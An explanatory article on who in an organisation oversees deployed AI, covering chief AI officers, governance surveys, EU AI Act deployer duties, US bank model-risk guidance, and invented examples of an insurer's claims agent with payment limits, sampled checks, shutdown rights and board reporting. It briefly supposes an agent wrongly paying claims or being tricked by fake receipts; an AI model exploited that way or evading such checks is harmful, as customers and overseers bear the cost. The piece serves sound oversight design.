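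Some organisations have merged the chief AI officer post with an older one. *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an official who was both federal CIO and chief AI officer. Combining the two jobs avoids arguments over who runs the AI systems, but it removes one person who might have objected to them. A company creating a chief AI officer post should first decide whether it needs the officer to promote the use of AI or to check it, and give the other job to somebody else.

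### What surveys show about who has the job

Survey results differ on who is in charge, largely because the surveys sampled different groups. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance* cites research by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which found that 67 per cent of companies gave the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. In a survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in March 2025, 28 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing it, and 17 per cent named the board.

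The IAPP figure probably overstates the role of privacy departments. According to IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, the association sent its 2025 governance survey to its own members. Companies without a privacy department are less likely to employ an IAPP member. McKinsey asked about oversight, which a chief executive can have while someone else does the daily work, so both figures could be accurate for the same company.

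The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that 77 per cent of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, including more than 85 per cent of those that used AI. But 48 per cent said they lacked the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI governance centre, told AdExchanger that "there isn't a consistent model yet".

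Privacy officers have practical advantages. They already keep records of what data each system uses, and EU law protects many of them from dismissal for doing their job. But an agent can delete a database or misstate a refund policy without misusing personal data, and a privacy officer may have no reason to look for such faults.

Naming someone responsible for AI risk does not prepare a company for an incident. According to Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), companies can usually say who is responsible, but few know what would happen if something went wrong. Schellman sells assessments of AI governance and so benefits from finding gaps, but a company can easily check whether the claim applies to it by asking the responsible person whom to call if something goes wrong overnight.

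### What EU law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers duties of their own when they use AI that it classes as high-risk, such as systems for choosing job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out
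- monitor the system, and keep its automatic records for at least six months where it controls them
- suspend the system if it has reason to think that even correct use may create a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider

The word "authority" implies that the overseer must be able to intervene, not only watch. A junior employee who sees a recruitment system rejecting every applicant over 50, but needs a director's permission to intervene, would probably not qualify. The law lets companies decide how to organise the oversight and does not require them to name an executive responsible for the risk. Banks and insurers that already follow EU financial rules on internal governance count as meeting the monitoring duty.

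These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment also weakened a separate duty for companies to ensure that people working with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures that support this understanding.

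A deployer can also take on the provider's much heavier duties by changing what a system is for. If a company buys a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the act. Whoever approves a new use therefore needs to ask the legal department before the system goes live.

### Model risk guidance for banks

US banks have years of experience with models that someone else may have built, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on checking these models, which generally required validation by people who had no part in developing or using them and no stake in the result.

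The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the earlier guidance. It keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who have the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get a model changed. But it says that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department.

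There is a good argument for this change. A separate team that does not understand a model can review it at length and still approve it with a fault that a knowledgeable colleague of the developer might find in an afternoon. However, examiners can judge a review's rigour only by studying it closely, whereas they can quickly check whether the reviewer reports to the developer's boss. The guidance still warns banks about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

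The new guidance also has less legal force. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and agents. The agencies promised to ask for comments on how banks should manage both, according to Davis Polk (2026). Banks therefore have more official advice on credit-scoring formulas than on agents that move money.

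For deployers, the most useful part of the Federal Reserve's guidance may be its advice on models from outside suppliers. A bank may never see a supplier's code, data or methods, but the Federal Reserve still expects the bank to learn how the model works, compare its output with actual outcomes and keep checking that it suits the task. An airline could do the same with a chatbot by comparing a sample of its answers with the airline's own rules every week.

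In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners, which follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence". The framework is not binding, but it suggests that banks name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and rehearse suspending the riskier systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received a similar set of questions and risk levels from their umbrella group in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

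### An insurer's claims agent

In an invented example, an American insurer receives 400 small claims a day for lost luggage and broken phones, averaging $300 per claim. It wants to use an AI agent to settle them. A claims handler costs the company $25 per claim, and the agent costs $2.

The head of claims is responsible for the risk and makes the main design decision, that the agent may pay claims of up to $1,000 but may not refuse any. The agent sends about 60 doubtful claims a day to a member of staff. If it could refuse claims, its mistakes would harm customers and save the department money, so the department would have little reason to look for them. Because the agent cannot refuse claims, the insurer bears most of the cost of its mistakes.

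The table shows the daily cost, assuming staff wrongly pay 2 per cent of the other 340 claims and the agent wrongly pays 3 per cent.

| | Staff only | Agent and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Handling claims | $10,000 | $2,300 |
| Checking a sample of the agent's payments | None | $500 |
| Wrong payments | $2,040 | $3,060 |
| Total | $12,040 | $5,860 |

The agent saves the company $6,180 a day even though it makes more mistakes than the staff it replaced. But if an update raised its error rate to 10 per cent, wrong payments would rise by $7,140 a day and the agent would cost more than the staff did.

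The chief risk officer (CRO) is the challenger. The CRO's staff test the agent before it starts and after every update, and they check 20 randomly chosen payments each day. The claims department pays for these checks because they are part of the cost of using the agent. The CRO decides how many to make, because if the head of claims decided, he or she could save about $180,000 a year by cancelling them.

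The head of claims and the CRO agree in advance that the agent will stop paying if a day's sample contains three or more errors. At the normal error rate of 3 per cent, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every seven weeks. If the error rate jumped to 10 per cent, the rule would have a 32 per cent chance of catching it on any given day and a 93 per cent chance of catching it within a week. On average the company would lose about $22,000 before the alarm. If the CRO thinks that is too much, the department can pay for a larger sample.

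Checking a sample of claims during the day will not stop a fraud at night. Suppose somebody discovers on a Saturday evening that the agent accepts photographs of fake receipts, and posts the trick online. By morning, 500 false claims of $1,000 each could cost the company $500,000. The agent pays out about $25,000 on a normal night, so the company sets a limit of $50,000 in its payment system, where the agent cannot change it. Once payments reach the limit, new claims wait for staff.

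The security engineer on call can also cut the agent's access to the payment system at any time, without asking anyone or proving that something is wrong. The head of claims and the CRO must both agree before anyone restarts the agent. The company can give the engineer this much freedom because a needless stop only makes about 100 customers wait until morning, a much smaller loss than a developer suffers when it halts a large training run by mistake.

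Every quarter, the CRO sends the board's risk committee one page. It lists the number of wrong payments, every stop and its cause, each change of model version, and any CRO objection that the head of claims overruled, in the CRO's own words. It also includes the results of a separate check on claims that staff refused, since staff may reject a claim too readily once the agent has marked it as doubtful. If an incident costs more than $250,000 or affects more than 100 customers, the committee's chair hears about it the same day. Once a year, internal audit asks the engineer on call, without warning, to switch the agent off and times how long it takes.

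The law would not require all of this. In the EU, insurers that use AI to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include luggage claims. Many US states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which insurers should make senior managers responsible for their AI programmes and answerable to the board. The bulletin does not specify who should be able to switch off an agent outside office hours.

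### A firm of 50 people

A pet insurer with 50 employees has no chief risk officer, chief information security officer or internal auditors, so most published advice does not fit it well. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) points out that governance frameworks mostly assume, without checking, that an organisation has the formal capacity to oversee AI.

If the firm handles 20 claims a day at the same costs, an agent could save it at most $460 a day. That would not pay for daily checks by a separate risk team, a night rota and a set of 2,000 test cases. These safeguards cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so a small firm should usually give its agent less freedom.

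Here the agent reads each claim and prepares the payment, and a claims handler approves it. At three minutes a claim, approvals take the handler an hour a day. The agent has no access to the firm's bank account, so nobody has to monitor it around the clock to stop it from paying. The handler can still approve claims without reading them properly, particularly after the agent has been right for months.

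The head of claims owns the risk, as at the larger insurer. The finance manager, who reports to the managing director, acts as challenger and spends an hour a week rechecking ten approved claims. The claims budget covers that hour. Either the head of claims or the finance manager can end the agent's access to the claims system, and the outside IT contractor holds written instructions to do so if one of them calls. The managing director and the firm's one outside director receive a half-page report every quarter, and a phone call if a mistake affects more than ten customers.

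A small firm has to accept a large AI developer's standard terms. It can choose a product that lets customers stay on one version for a few months, and run 50 old claims through the new version before switching. That test would reveal a jump in errors from 2 per cent to 20 per cent but would probably miss a rise to 4 per cent. The EU gives small firms some relief, such as simpler paperwork and lower penalties, but White & Case note that many of the requirements stay the same.

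The weakest point is the challenger's independence. The finance manager may be reluctant to find fault with the agent if the managing director bought it and is proud of it. The outside director can help by speaking to the finance manager alone twice a year, and the firm's accountants could recheck a few claims during their annual visit. If the firm later wants the agent to pay claims overnight, it should first decide who will be on call.
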